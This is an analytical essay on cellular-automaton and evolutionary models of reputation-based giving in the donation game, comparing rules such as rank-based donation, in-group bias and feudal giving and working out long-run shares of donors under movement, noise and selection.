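Rules 34 and 187 are the same rule with the labels "high" and "low" swapped, and Wolfram lists them as equivalent. Under rule 34, an agent becomes high if it was low and its right neighbour was high. Swapping the labels gives rule 187, under which an agent becomes low if it was high and its right neighbour was low. Rules 48 and 243 are equivalent in the same way. Wherever a feudal donor gives to a higher neighbour, a rank-based donor in the relabelled row refuses a lower one.

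### When a donor cannot choose

A donor with two neighbours may find both eligible. Kowalik and colleagues use the term hesitation when the donor cannot decide between them and gives to neither. The remaining three rules add hesitation to each of the three ways of choosing recipients.

Under in-group bias with hesitation, an agent gives only if exactly one neighbour is its peer. This happens whenever the two neighbours have different reputations, whatever the donor's own reputation. The situations are H H L, H L L, L H H and L L H, which define rule 90.

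Under the feudal rule, a donor can hesitate only when it is a low agent between two high ones. If the donor does not give in that case, rule 50 becomes rule 18, in which a low agent gives if exactly one neighbour is high.

Under rank-based donation, a low donor always has two eligible neighbours, because nobody ranks below it. If it hesitates every time, low agents never give. High agents give only when exactly one neighbour is high, and the result is rule 72. But a low donor with one high and one low neighbour might always prefer one type. It would then hesitate only when its neighbours were alike, which again produces rule 90.

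Hesitation does the most damage when every agent has a high reputation. Under rules 90 and 72, each agent then has two equally deserving neighbours and gives to neither, so everyone is low in the next round and nobody gives again. The feudal rule leads to the same outcome with or without hesitation, because high agents never give under it.

This depends on a strong assumption about what people do when they can't decide. If donors tossed a coin between two eligible neighbours, they would always give to one of them, and their reputations would develop exactly as they do when donors don't hesitate.

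### Fifty cells

Kowalik and colleagues first ran each rule for 50 rounds on a row of 50 cells with random starting reputations. Some rules produced repeating patterns and others chaotic ones. Rule 153 produced triangular pockets of high reputation, and rule 18 produced triangular pockets of low reputation.

Most agents reached a high reputation under the three rank-based rules without hesitation (rules 251, 187 and 243). Nearly all did so under in-group bias (rule 219), a result Kowalik and colleagues found particularly surprising. Only a small fraction kept a high reputation under rule 72. At least half the agents had low reputations under rules 50, 48, 34, 18 and 90.

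The result for in-group bias is less surprising given how many donors have a neighbour with the same reputation. If reputations are random, a donor differs from both neighbours only one time in four, so three quarters of agents can give in the first round.

### Long-run shares of donors

Pictures of 50 cells can show which rules lead to more giving, but not exactly how much. Kowalik and colleagues don't calculate long-run shares. The calculation below, which is not theirs, works them out from the rules for an infinitely long line on which each agent starts high or low with equal probability.

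| Rule | Donor choice rule | Share who give | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | Rank-based | 1 | Nobody |
| 219 | In-group bias | 15/16 | The same agents every time |
| 187, 243 | Rank-based, one side | 3/4 | Different agents in turn |
| 195, 153 | In-group bias, one side | 1/2 | Different agents, irregularly |
| 90 | In-group or rank-based, with hesitation | 1/2 | Different agents, irregularly |
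| 50 | Feudal | 1/2 | Everyone, every second round |
| 48, 34 | Feudal, one side | 1/4 | Different agents in turn |
| 18 | Feudal, with hesitation | 1/4 | Different agents, irregularly |
| 72 | Rank-based, with hesitation | 1/8 | The same agents every time |

All of these shares agree with the long-run densities in Wolfram's tables. For some rules, Wolfram lists only the equivalent rule with high and low swapped, so the comparison requires swapping them back.

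Under **Rule 219**, an agent refuses in the first round only if it differs from both neighbours. This happens in two of the eight situations, H L H and L H L, so a quarter of agents are low after the first round.

In the second round, a low agent with a low neighbour has a peer again, so it gives and recovers. A low agent between two high ones gives to nobody and stays low. Its neighbours are both high at this point only if each had a peer at the start, and that peer must have been the neighbour on the side away from the low agent. Two of the 2⁵ = 32 possible starting patterns of five agents meet this condition, H H L H H and L L H L L, so the share of agents still low is 2/32 = 1/16.

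No high agent loses its reputation in the second round, because that would require two low neighbours. Both neighbours could be low only if they had differed from the agent at the start, and then it would have been low too. After the second round, every high agent has at least one high neighbour and no low agent has one, so nothing changes after that.

In *Sequences of preimages in elementary cellular automata*, Fukś (2013) reaches the same figure by counting the starting patterns that lead to each outcome. He gives a density of 1/16 for rule 36, which is rule 219 with high and low exchanged, and describes it as unchanging after two steps.

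**Rule 34.** An agent gives in the first round if it is low and its right neighbour is high, which has a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Two adjacent agents can't both give, because the one on the right would have to be high for its neighbour to give and low to give itself. So after the first round, every high agent has a low agent on its left. In the second round, that low agent gives, while the high agent refuses and becomes low because it has no neighbour higher than itself. The pattern therefore moves one place left each round, and the share of donors stays at 1/4.

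Under this rule, every gift after the first round rewards the recipient for giving in the previous round. As in the earlier example, Cleo helps Ann because Ann has just helped Ben. This is a very pure form of indirect reciprocity, yet three quarters of agents refuse in any given round, because a donor who has earned a high reputation has to stop giving.

**Rules 187 and 243.** Rule 187 is rule 34 with the labels exchanged, so the share of low agents is 1/4 and the share of donors is 3/4. Refusals, rather than gifts, move along the line. Rules 48 and 243 work like rules 34 and 187, respectively, but in the opposite direction.

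If a share p of agents start high, the long-run share of donors is p(1 − p) under rule 34 (one-sided feudal giving) and 1 − p(1 − p) under rule 187 (one-sided rank-based giving). Because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, starting with half the agents high makes giving most common under rule 34 and least common under rule 187. If 90% of agents start high, 9% give under rule 34 and 91% under rule 187.

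Under **Rule 251**, an agent refuses only if it is high and both neighbours are low. It is low after t rounds only if the 2t + 1 agents centred on it began in one particular alternating pattern of high and low, which has probability 1/2^(2t+1). The share of low agents is therefore 1/8 after the first round and falls by three quarters in each later round.

Under **Rule 50**, high agents never give, so every high agent is low in the next round. After the first round there are never three high agents in a row, because all three would have been low the round before, leaving the middle one with no high neighbour to give to. Every high agent therefore has a low neighbour, who gives and becomes high. The first agent, now low, then has a high neighbour to give to, so an agent that has given once keeps giving every second round. According to Fukś, the share of donors after t rounds is 1/2 − 1/2^(2t+1),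 which is 3/8 after one round and 15/32 after two.

Restricting donors to one neighbour lowers the share of donors by a quarter of the population, from 1/2 to 1/4 under the feudal rule and from 1 to 3/4 under the rank-based rule. Kowalik and colleagues call the reduction significant for feudal giving and slight for rank-based giving, which is fair in relative terms because the share falls by half under the first rule and by a quarter under the second. Under in-group bias the drop is larger, from 15/16 to 1/2, because a donor at the edge of a group who may consider only one neighbour is half as likely to find a peer.

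**Rules 195, 153 and 90.** Under rules 195 and 153, giving depends only on whether the donor's reputation matches that of one neighbour. Under rule 90, it depends only on whether the two neighbours' reputations differ. With random reputations, each condition holds with probability 1/2. The new reputations are then equally random, so the share remains 1/2 in every round. *Exponential convergence to equilibrium in cellular automata asymptotically emulating identity* (2013) gives this as a known result for all surjective rules, those under which every pattern can arise from some earlier one.

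These three shares are the most sensitive to the assumption of an unlimited line. On a ring of 64 agents, rule 90 leaves everyone with a low reputation after at most 32 rounds, whatever the starting reputations, and rules 195 and 153 leave everyone with a high reputation after at most 64. This happens because, on a ring whose size is a power of two, each starting reputation eventually influences the same agent by two routes, and the two influences cancel out. Under rule 90, the routes run round the ring in opposite directions. Under rules 195 and 153, where donors look to one side only, one influence travels all the way round the ring and meets the one that stayed in place. Rings of 50 or 100 cells, the sizes Kowalik and colleagues use, do not have this property.

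Under **Rule 72**, a high agent gives only if exactly one neighbour is high, and low agents never give. Two high agents with low agents on either side therefore keep giving to each other forever. In a longer run of high agents, those in the middle have two high neighbours, so they do not give and become low. The two at the ends then have no high neighbour and become low too. An agent's chance of starting in a run of exactly two is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. All lasting cooperation is between two agents who give only to each other, so it is direct rather than indirect reciprocity.

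**Rule 18** is the hardest case, and the figure of 1/4 rests partly on a conjecture. Sabrié and Törmä (2023), in *Limit dynamics of elementary cellular automaton 18*, explain that the rule has the same effect as rule 90 wherever the gaps between high agents contain an odd number of low agents. In such a stretch, high agents can occupy only every second place. They fill about half of those places, so about a quarter of all agents are high.

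Gaps with an even number of low agents, including zero, are exceptions called kinks. Kinks move, no new ones appear, and two that meet both disappear. *Randomized Cellular Automata* reports a finding by the physicist Peter Grassberger that the density of kinks falls in proportion to 1/√t, so it halves each time the elapsed time t quadruples. If so, the share of donors approaches 1/4. Sabrié and Törmä found an error in a published proof that the density falls to zero, so they treat that claim as a conjecture.

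### The agent that in-group bias shuts out

Rules 50 and 219 (in-group bias) differ both in how many agents refuse and in which agents do. Under rule 50, half the agents refuse in each round, but every agent gives half the time. Under rule 219, only one agent in sixteen refuses, and it is always the same one.

This agent has a low reputation and stands between two agents with high reputations. It can regain a high reputation only by giving, but in-group bias allows it to give only to a peer, and neither neighbour is one. Its neighbours give to the peers on their other sides, so the low agent receives nothing. Even a gift from a neighbour would not restore its reputation, because receiving doesn't affect reputation.

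A good starting reputation does little to protect an agent from permanent exclusion. The middle agent is shut out in two starting patterns, H H L H H and L L H L L, and in the second it starts high. When half the agents start high, half of those shut out therefore began with a good reputation. The extreme case is a row with one high agent and the rest low. In the first round the low agents give to one another and become high, while the high agent, which has no high neighbour, refuses to give and becomes low. It is the only low agent in the row from then on.

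If two neighbouring agents both have low reputations, each is a peer of the other, so both give and both recover. Only a low-reputation agent with no such neighbour stays excluded.

The proportion excluded also depends surprisingly little on how many agents begin with good reputations. If a share p starts high, the excluded share is

p(1 − p) × [1 − 3p(1 − p)].

This is 6.25% at p = 1/2 and about 6.6% at p = 0.9, and it never exceeds 1/12. It is the same at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9 because in-group bias depends only on whether reputations match, not on whether they are good.

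If one agent in sixteen is excluded, we would expect about three excluded agents on a row of 50 cells, which is consistent with the finding that nearly everyone reached a high reputation. Kowalik and colleagues later write that all cells end up donating under rule 219, but they base this on the median reputation, which would not show such a small minority.

A different donor choice rule would help a low agent who is already alone among high ones, but a more lenient assessment rule would not. Such an agent refuses good recipients, and all four common assessment rules count that as bad. Rules 251 and 219 differ only in the situation H L H, which has the value 32. Under rank-based donation, a low agent between two high ones may give to a high neighbour, and one such gift restores its reputation. The leading eight norms all offer a similar way to regain a good reputation.

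## The same rules when agents move, misperceive and reproduce

Under in-group bias, an excluded agent stays excluded because its neighbours never change. If agents could move, it might land beside another agent of low reputation, and both could then give and recover their reputations. Kowalik and colleagues tested movement on a ring of 100 cells by swapping random pairs of agents between rounds. They ran each rule for 300 rounds and varied the number of swaps from 0 to 100 per round. Agents kept their reputations when they moved.

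Swaps increased giving under the one-sided rank-based rules (187 and 243), and a few per round were enough for most of the increase. They also increased giving slightly under rule 18, the feudal rule with hesitation. Giving fell under the other feudal rules (50, 48 and 34) and disappeared under rule 72. It hardly changed under the remaining rules (251, 219, 195, 153 and 90).

### New neighbours every round

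A short calculation, which is not in the paper, explains this pattern. It assumes that each agent gets two new random neighbours every round. This is nearly true with 100 swaps per round. If the program draws each pair independently, both members of a neighbouring pair keep their places only about 2% of the time. An agent's reputation is then almost unrelated to its neighbours' reputations, so the share of high agents in the next round, p', can be calculated from the current share, p, alone. This is a mean-field approximation, which *Approximating dynamics of a number-conserving cellular automaton by a finite-dimensional dynamical system* (2026) describes as neglecting correlations between sites.

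Under rule 50, an agent gives if it is low, which has probability 1 − p, and at least one neighbour is high, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². So

p' = (1 − p)(2p − p²).

If half the agents start high, the share falls to 0.375, then rises to 0.381 and 0.382, where it stays. Setting p' equal to p and dividing by p gives p² − 3p + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

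Under rule 34, only the right neighbour counts, so

p' = p(1 − p).

The share falls by p² in every round, so it keeps falling towards 0. It falls quickly at first, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.19, but then so slowly that it is still about 1% after 100 rounds.

The table gives the same calculation for all twelve rules, next to the shares for agents that stay in place. Half the agents start high in both cases.

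| Rule | Donor choice rule | Share in the next round, p' | Fixed positions | New neighbours every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | Rank-based | 1 − p(1 − p)² | 1 | 1 |
| 219 | In-group bias | 1 − p(1 − p) | 15/16 | 1 |
| 187, 243 | Rank-based, one side | 1 − p(1 − p) | 3/4 | 1 |
| 195, 153 | In-group bias, one side | p² + (1 − p)² | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 90 | In-group or rank-based, with hesitation | 2p(1 − p) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
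| 50 | Feudal | (1 − p)(2p − p²) | 1/2 | 0.382 |
| 18 | Feudal, with hesitation | 2p(1 − p)² | 1/4 | 0.293 |
| 48, 34 | Feudal, one side | p(1 − p) | 1/4 | 0 |
| 72 | Rank-based, with hesitation | 2p²(1 − p) | 1/8 | 0 |

Every change in the last two columns matches what happened when agents swapped places, except for a small rise under rule 219 that the paper's measure could not have detected.

In *Randomized Cellular Automata*, the physicist Nino Boccara had already tested some of these rules differently, giving each cell random neighbours that it kept permanently. The share came close to 0.293 under rule 18 and stayed at 1/2 under rules 90, 153 and 195. For these rules, random neighbours may be enough for the approximation to work, even if they never change. They are not enough for rule 184, which is not one of the twelve. The approximation predicts that the share never changes under this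 rule, but a starting share of 70% turned into an average of 13% on some of Boccara's random networks and 97% on others.

The approximation is safer when agents keep moving. Fukś (2023) recounts in *Remembering Nino Boccara (1931–2018)* that Boccara and his student K. Cheong introduced this kind of swapping around 1992 in an epidemic model. They found that the mean-field prediction became correct as the swapping rate grew without limit.

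### What staying in place protects

Fixed neighbourhoods protect giving under rules 50, 48, 34 and 72 but hold it back under rules 187, 243, 219 and 18. So local interaction can help or hinder giving, even when the assessment rule is the same throughout.

Rule 50 does better with fixed positions because neighbouring agents settle into a pattern in which every low agent has a high neighbour to give to. If neighbours are random, 38% of low agents are between two other low agents and have nobody to give to.

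Under rule 72, the only lasting donors are pairs of high agents who give to each other. With just one swap per round, the chance that one of the two has to move is 4% each round, so a pair lasts about 25 rounds on average. The loss is permanent because low agents never give under this rule.

Mixing increases giving under rule 187 and reduces it under rule 34, for the same reason. Under rule 187, low agents always give, and refusals move left along the line. If a swap puts two low agents side by side, only the agent to the left of the pair can refuse. This leaves one refusal where there were two, and the rule cannot create new ones. Gifts are likewise lost under rule 34, where two high agents side by side attract one gift instead of two, so mixing gradually removes the giving.

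On a finite ring, neither process quite finishes. As long as one agent is low under rule 187, the agent on its left will be the next to refuse. A ring of 100 agents therefore ends with 99 donors per round under rule 187 and one under rule 34. With thorough mixing, reaching these end states takes roughly 100 rounds.

Rule 18 gains from mixing because donors are less often unable to decide. With fixed positions, one agent in eight is a low agent between two high ones and cannot decide, compared with about one in sixteen when neighbours are random.

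### The minority that the median hides

Movement also helps the agents that in-group bias excludes, by bringing them together. But on a finite ring, one excluded agent may remain after the others have recovered. Wherever it moves, both its neighbours have high reputations, so it never meets another excluded agent and never gives again.

Kowalik and colleagues report no change under rule 219 when agents move, but they measure the median reputation, which is perfect whether or not the excluded minority recovers. Movement may therefore make no difference, or it may let nearly all the excluded agents recover.

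When positions are fixed under rule 72, the median also hides the pairs who help each other in every round. Seven in eight agents soon stop giving, so the median agent almost never gives. A mean, or a count of agents that never give, would have revealed both minorities.

### Moving in one direction

In a second test of movement, every even-numbered agent moved two cells to the right in each round while the others stayed where they were. A moving agent and a stationary one are neighbours for two rounds and then spend 48 rounds apart before they meet again.

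Giving hardly changed even though agents constantly changed neighbours. It was slightly higher than with fixed positions under rules 187 and 243, and slightly lower under rules 48 and 34. The results changed most under rule 50, where the median agent had a high reputation in about 140 of the 300 rounds and giving fell more slowly when Kowalik and colleagues added random swaps.

New neighbours alone are therefore not enough to produce the effects of mixing. Even-numbered agents keep their order when they all move together, so patterns of reputation can survive and travel with them. Under rule 50, groups of high-reputation and low-reputation agents moved diagonally across the plots. Random swaps broke up these patterns, and most were gone by about 20 swaps per round.

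### When donors misjudge recipients

Next, Kowalik and colleagues added perception noise, the probability that a donor sees a high neighbour as low or a low neighbour as high. They varied it from 0% to 100%.

Mistakes reduced giving under the most generous rules (251, 219, 187 and 243) and increased it under rules 18, 48 and 34. Under rule 50, giving fell, then recovered a little once donors were wrong more than about 60% of the time. Mistakes had no effect under rules 90, 153, 195 and 72.

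Most of this follows from three cases that are easy to calculate. If donors are wrong half the time, the reputations they see are random. Under rule 251, a high donor refuses only if both neighbours seem low, so it gives three times in four, while a low donor always gives. The share of high agents then settles where p = (3/4)p + (1 − p), which is 80%. If donors are always wrong, they in effect follow a different rule. Under in-group bias, for example, they give if at least one neighbour's reputation differs from their own, which is rule 126. *Supervised and unsupervised learning with numerical computation for the Wolfram cellular automata* (2025) reports simulations in which the long-run share of high agents under that rule is 1/2.

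| Rule | Donors never wrong | Wrong half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| 219 | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| 187, 243 | 75% | 67% | 56% |
| 195, 153, 90 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 48, 34 | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| 18 | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| 72 | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% |

These are the shares of agents who give when positions are fixed. Several figures in the last column are averages over successive rounds, because giving alternates between a high and a low level. They come from Fukś's density formulas for the equivalent rules.

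Misjudgement helps cooperation under the feudal rules because donors give to agents they would otherwise have refused. Under rule 34, a low donor whose right neighbour is also low should refuse, but it gives if it mistakes the neighbour for a superior. Giving raises the donor's reputation, so the agent on its left then has someone to give to. The extra giving doesn't depend on whether recipients deserve it, so it is hard to count this as a success for reputation.

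The calculation also explains why swapping changed the effect of donors' errors. With fixed positions, giving under rule 50 falls from 50% to 43% and then returns to 50% as errors become more frequent. With random neighbours, it rises from 38% when donors are never wrong to 43% when they are wrong half the time, and averages 50% when they are always wrong. Kowalik and colleagues likewise found that giving rose steadily, without the dip, at more than about 20 swaps per round.

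Two of their results fit less well. Rule 72 seems immune to mistakes only because the median agent was already hardly giving. Any steady rate of mistakes eventually breaks up the pairs who support each other. Under rule 18, the paper reports a slight peak when donors are wrong about 70% of the time. This rule depends only on whether a low donor's neighbours differ, so two mistakes cancel out. If donors misjudge each neighbour independently, error rates of 70% and 30% should have the same effect. The peak may be chance variation, or the program may handle mistakes differently.

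### When observers miss a gift

The other kind of mistake in the automaton is action noise. The recipient gets the gift, but observers think the donor refused, so the donor's reputation becomes low. Observers never mistake a refusal for a gift.

Action noise reduced giving under every rule except 72, where there was little giving to begin with. Giving declined gradually under rules 251 and 195. Under rules 219, 187, 243, 34 and 48, even a little noise reduced it sharply. Under rules 50, 90 and 18, giving held steady at first, then declined as noise increased.

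The outcome depends on how easily an agent can recover from a mistaken judgement. Under rule 251, a low agent always gives, so one mistake is normally corrected after a round. Under rule 219, an agent whose gift goes unnoticed may stay low if both its neighbours are high, because it has no low neighbour to give to until observers make another mistake about someone nearby. Under rules 187 and 243, each mistake starts a new refusal that travels along the line.

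Rules 34 and 48 are even more fragile. Each gift prompts the next, so a single mistake ends a chain of gifts, and nothing can start another. If observers miss 1% of gifts, average giving over 300 rounds falls from 25% to about 8%.

In *Crossover of a nonequilibrium system studied by coherent anomaly method*, Ódor studied almost the same problem for rule 18, using a version in which a cell that should become high does so only with a certain probability. In simulations with fixed positions, high cells died out if this probability was below about 0.81. In the donation game, this means that giving under rule 18 eventually stops if observers miss more than about 19% of gifts. The mean-field threshold is 0.5, so with random neighbours giving can survive until observers miss half of all gifts. Ódor found that long-range swaps gradually move the system from one kind of behaviour to the other.

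This may be why Kowalik and colleagues found that swapping increased giving under rule 18 when noise was moderate. Swapping also increased giving under rules 187 and 243, but reduced it under rules 34, 48 and 50. It had little effect under rule 251 at any level of action noise.

### Selection without a cost of giving

So far, all agents have followed the same rule, but Kowalik and colleagues also let the twelve rules compete. They assigned each of 100 agents a rule at random and ran the model for 5,000 generations of 300 rounds each. A donor with two eligible neighbours split its gift equally between them, unless its rule involved hesitation. Agents had offspring in proportion to the donations they received. Offspring inherited their parent's rule, except that one in a thousand switched to another and was more likely to switch to a similar one.

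Without noise or movement, rule 187 usually took over within a few dozen generations. Rule 251 later replaced it, though this could take several thousand generations. The paper doesn't explain why rule 187 led so often when rule 243, its mirror image, ought to do equally well.

The slow change from 187 to 251 is easier to understand. The two rules differ only when a high donor has a high neighbour on its left and a low one on its right. Under rule 187 the donor refuses, while under rule 251 it gives to the left. An agent following rule 251 can therefore stop a refusal that is travelling along the line. Once the refusals have gone, everyone gives in every round under either rule, so neither brings in more donations on average. Selection then barely favours either rule, and chance may decide how long the takeover lasts.

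The larger problem is that giving doesn't lower an agent's fitness in this test, because fitness counts only donations received. An agent that gives in every round gains a high reputation at no loss to itself, so the most generous rules unsurprisingly win. The set of competing rules also leaves out rule 0, under which an agent never gives. The experiment therefore shows which of twelve rules receives the most donations, but not whether any of them would persist among free riders.

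This could matter a lot. Suppose b = 5, c = 1, and one agent that never gives sits in a row of high agents following rule 251. The rule works well so far, because both neighbours give to the agents on their other sides and the free rider earns nothing. Each of those neighbours receives half a gift, worth 2.5, and loses 1 by giving, which leaves it with 1.5.

But when an agent following rule 251 is between two free riders, it refuses them both and becomes low. In the next round they are its equals, so it gives to them and becomes high again, and the cycle repeats. On average it loses 0.5 per round, while each free rider gains 1.25 from it. So free riders could profit in some places even if a single one could not. Whether they would spread depends on how agents reproduce and where their offspring live, and only a simulation with costs could settle that.

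When agents randomly swapped places, the leading rules rose and fell more often, though rules 187 and 251 still dominated over time. When agents also moved in one direction, a single random swap per round was enough to keep all twelve rules in the population in more equal numbers.

### Fatigue

Kowalik and colleagues also limited how often agents could give. An agent that had given in each of the last n rounds became tired and couldn't give in the next one. With this limit, rules 187 and 251 no longer dominated in the long run, and different rules led at different times.

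Fatigue especially hurts generous agents. An agent following rule 251 would otherwise give in every round, but fatigue sometimes forces it to refuse and lose its reputation. Feudal donors never give twice in a row, so fatigue never affects them.

The paper likens these cycles to those in Nowak and Sigmund's image-scoring model. The curves may look alike, but their causes differ. In the image-scoring model, unconditional cooperators spread by chance once discriminators had driven out the defectors, which let defectors return. When Nowak and Sigmund removed the unconditional cooperators, cooperation lasted much longer. The automaton has neither defectors nor unconditional cooperators, and because giving is free, nobody can exploit others as those defectors did.

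### Neighbours in an image-scoring model

The last experiment in the paper does include a cost. It adapts a model from Griffiths and Oren's *Generosity and the Emergence of Forgiveness in the Donation Game* (2023), which added noise to Nowak and Sigmund's model. In each generation, Griffiths and Oren drew 300 random pairs from 100 agents, so each agent was a donor and a recipient about three times each. A gift cost the donor 0.1 and was worth 1 to the recipient.

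Every agent starts with an image score of 0, and scores can range from −5 to 5. Agents inherit a threshold and give to recipients whose score is at least that high. They assess each other privately. At the end of each generation, agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, with a small chance of mutation. Griffiths and Oren averaged the results over 100 runs of 100,000 generations.

Both models have perception noise and action noise, but the terms mean different things.

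| | In the cellular automaton | In the image-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception noise** | A donor misjudges a recipient's reputation | An observer mistakes a gift for a refusal, or a refusal for a gift |
| **Action noise** | Observers miss a gift that the recipient did get | An intended gift fails, the donor pays nothing, and it looks like a refusal |

With random pairs, cooperation survived small amounts of noise, but payoffs fell steeply as noise increased. Perception noise did more damage than action noise, and the two together did the most.

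Griffiths and Oren then looked for remedies. Average payoffs rose if donors gave in 1% to 5% of the cases where their threshold required refusal. Judging some refusals leniently also helped, though less. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* had found that lenient judgement reduced cooperation when reputations could only be good or bad, so leniency may work better with a finer scale. A little noise combined with generosity led to higher payoffs than no noise, which Griffiths and Oren say they can't fully explain.

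They also let agents evolve their own willingness to forgive, with more forgiveness for recipients of higher standing. This worked less well than the same fixed generosity for everyone, possibly because the evolving agents almost never forgave recipients with negative scores, even when noise had caused those scores.

Kowalik and colleagues replaced the random pairs with pairs of nearest neighbours. Without noise, average payoffs were about 15% higher than with random pairs. With both kinds of noise at 20%, they were nearly 300% higher.

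The second figure is large partly because random pairing did so badly. If the adapted model kept the original settings, the highest possible average payoff was 300 × 0.9 / 100 = 2.7 per agent in each generation, or 2.16 if a fifth of all gifts failed. At that failure rate, neighbours could earn almost four times as much as random pairs only if the random pairs earned no more than about 0.55. Cooperation had therefore largely collapsed under random pairing.

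Repeated meetings are an obvious possible cause. Any two agents meet about 0.06 times per generation with random pairing, while two neighbours on a ring meet about three times. After an agent refuses somebody, the chance that the next donor it faces will be the agent it refused is about 1% in a random population and 50% on a ring. An agent that refuses its neighbour will often need that neighbour's help soon afterwards, so some of the gain may come from direct reciprocity.

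Clusters of relatives are another possible cause. If offspring live near their parents, cooperators will cluster, as they do in the network models without reputations, but the paper doesn't specify where offspring live. Local information is a less likely cause, because the change affects who plays with whom, not who can observe an act.

Another experiment could separate the first two explanations. Agents would keep the same neighbours throughout a generation, but their offspring would take random places on the ring. This would preserve repeated meetings while removing family clusters. Any gain that remained would not depend on relatives living side by side.

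## Evolutionary simulations of giving by relative reputation

Donors lost nothing by giving when the twelve automaton rules competed, so the results did not show whether donors who follow such rules could survive among free riders. In *A Dominant Social Comparison Heuristic Unites Alternative Mechanisms*, Whitaker, Colombo and colleagues (2016) had already simulated a contest of this kind in a well-mixed population. In their simulations, giving lowers the donor's payoff, and strategies with higher payoffs leave more offspring.

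### Eight strategies

A donor compares the recipient's reputation with its own and finds it similar, higher or lower. A strategy is a triple (s, u, d) that specifies whether the donor helps in each case, with 1 for help and 0 for refusal. This gives 2³ = 8 strategies.

| Strategy | Whom the donor helps | Also known as |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Nobody | Defector |
| (1, 0, 0) | Equals | In-group bias |
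| (0, 1, 0) | Those of higher reputation | Feudal rule |
| (0, 0, 1) | Those of lower reputation | |
| (1, 1, 0) | Equals and those of higher reputation | Rank-based donation |
| (1, 0, 1) | Equals and those of lower reputation | |
| (0, 1, 1) | Everyone except equals | |
| (1, 1, 1) | Everyone | Unconditional cooperator |

Kowalik and colleagues later used the three named rules in the middle on a line of cells. Under (1, 0, 0), an agent's group consists of whoever currently has a similar reputation, so agents change groups as their reputations change.

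The list does not include the ordinary discriminator, which helps an equal if both agents are good and refuses if both are bad. A triple cannot encode this rule because it has only one entry for equals. Rank-based donation therefore never competed against the best-known strategy in the field.

### The contest

Each simulation had 100 agents and ran for 100,000 generations. A generation consisted of 5,000 games between random pairs, so an agent was a donor and a recipient about 50 times each. Scores were public, started at 0 in each generation, and could range from −5 to 5. After the games, agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and one offspring in a hundred switched to a random strategy.

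Whitaker and colleagues compared image scoring with versions of standing and judging that they had adapted to relative scores. They did not make clear what happens to a donor's score when the donor refuses someone of lower reputation. In a follow-up, *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (2018), Whitaker, Colombo and Rand state that the score stays the same under standing. The table applies the same rule to judging, which is an assumption.

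| Assessment rule | Helps an equal or higher recipient | Refuses an equal or higher recipient | Helps a lower recipient | Refuses a lower recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Standing | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Judging | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Under image scoring, rank-based donation was clearly the most common strategy when the cost of giving was at most a quarter of the benefit. When the cost was half the benefit, agents using this strategy still earned more than the others, but nobody earned much. When the cost was three quarters of the benefit, agents hardly ever gave.

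Agents gave far more often under standing and judging than under image scoring. They gave in more than 90% of games when c/b was 0.1, and in nearly 90% when it was 0.85, where the benefit of a gift is only about 18% greater than its cost. The rules aren't quite comparable, because image scoring counted scores one point apart as similar, while standing and judging required equal scores.

### How donors raise the standard for one another

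Suppose Ann and Ben both have a score of 0. Ann gives to Cleo and rises to 1. Ben has done nothing wrong, but he now ranks below Ann, who will refuse him until he catches up. He can catch up on his next turn as donor, because rank-based donation lets him give to anyone at his own level or above. His gift may then put him ahead of somebody else. Whitaker and colleagues attribute the strategy's success to this need to keep pace with others' giving to stay eligible for help.

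The race ends only because scores have a maximum of 5. Once every agent reaches it, all are equals and everyone gives. In a mean-field calculation, which is not in the paper, a population of rank-based donors under standing makes no mistakes, and each agent refuses about three times in its 50 turns, while scores are still climbing. Donors therefore give about 94% of the time, so the reported figure of over 90% is close to the most this strategy could achieve. Without a maximum, the same calculation has donors refusing more than a third of the time, because some agents would always be ahead of others.

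The same reasoning suggests why the other two rules did worse. Feudal donors refuse their equals, so they stop giving once scores are level. Under in-group bias, an agent that falls behind can recover only by meeting another that has fallen equally far, much like the excluded agent on the line of cells.

### Driving out defectors

Whitaker and colleagues also tested whether a minority of rank-based donors could take over a population of defectors. There were no mutations, the benefit was four times the cost, and perception and execution errors both occurred at a rate of 5%. When 10 of the 100 agents were rank-based donors, defectors disappeared in 98.7% of 1,000 runs under standing and in 99.2% under judging. Under image scoring, rank-based donors had to start as more than 40% of the population to do about as well.

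Starting from 5% of the population, rank-based donors eliminated defectors in about ten generations under standing or judging, but never under image scoring. Starting from 40%, they eliminated defectors in three to four generations under standing or judging and in seven to eight under image scoring.

Image scoring does badly here because refusing defectors lowers donors' scores to nearly the defectors' level. Suppose there are 10 rank-based donors and 90 defectors. A donor meets a defector about nine times in ten, refuses, and loses a point each time. The defectors soon fall to −5. When the donor reaches −4, the defectors count as similar, so it helps one and rises to −3. It then refuses the next and drops back to −4. It therefore helps almost every second defector it meets.

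With b = 4 and c = 1, and ignoring errors and the first few turns, such a donor loses about 0.14 for every turn it has in each role, while a defector gains about 0.18. Under standing, a donor can refuse defectors without losing points. Its score stays above theirs, so it gives almost only to other donors and earns up to 0.27, while defectors earn almost nothing.

This test included only two strategies and left out unconditional cooperators, the usual threat to discriminators. The main simulations included unconditional cooperators, and rank-based donation did better than they did.

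Failures to carry out an intended gift generally reduced cooperation more than misread reputations did. Under image scoring, these failures reduced cooperation less if agents also sometimes gave by accident.

### The match with the leading eight

With only two reputations, the rules prescribe the following.

| Donor and recipient | Rank-based | Discriminator | In-group bias | Feudal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
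| Good, good | Help | Help | Help | Refuse |
| Good, bad | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bad, good | Help | Help | Refuse | Help |
| Bad, bad | Help | Refuse | Help | Refuse |

Whitaker and colleagues argue that rank-based donation exactly describes what donors do under the leading eight norms. This is true of the first three rows, and they treat the last, where a bad donor meets a bad recipient, as irrelevant. But the list in Murase and Hilbe (2024), *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, shows that a bad donor should help a bad recipient under only two of the eight norms, L1 and L2, and should refuse under the other six.

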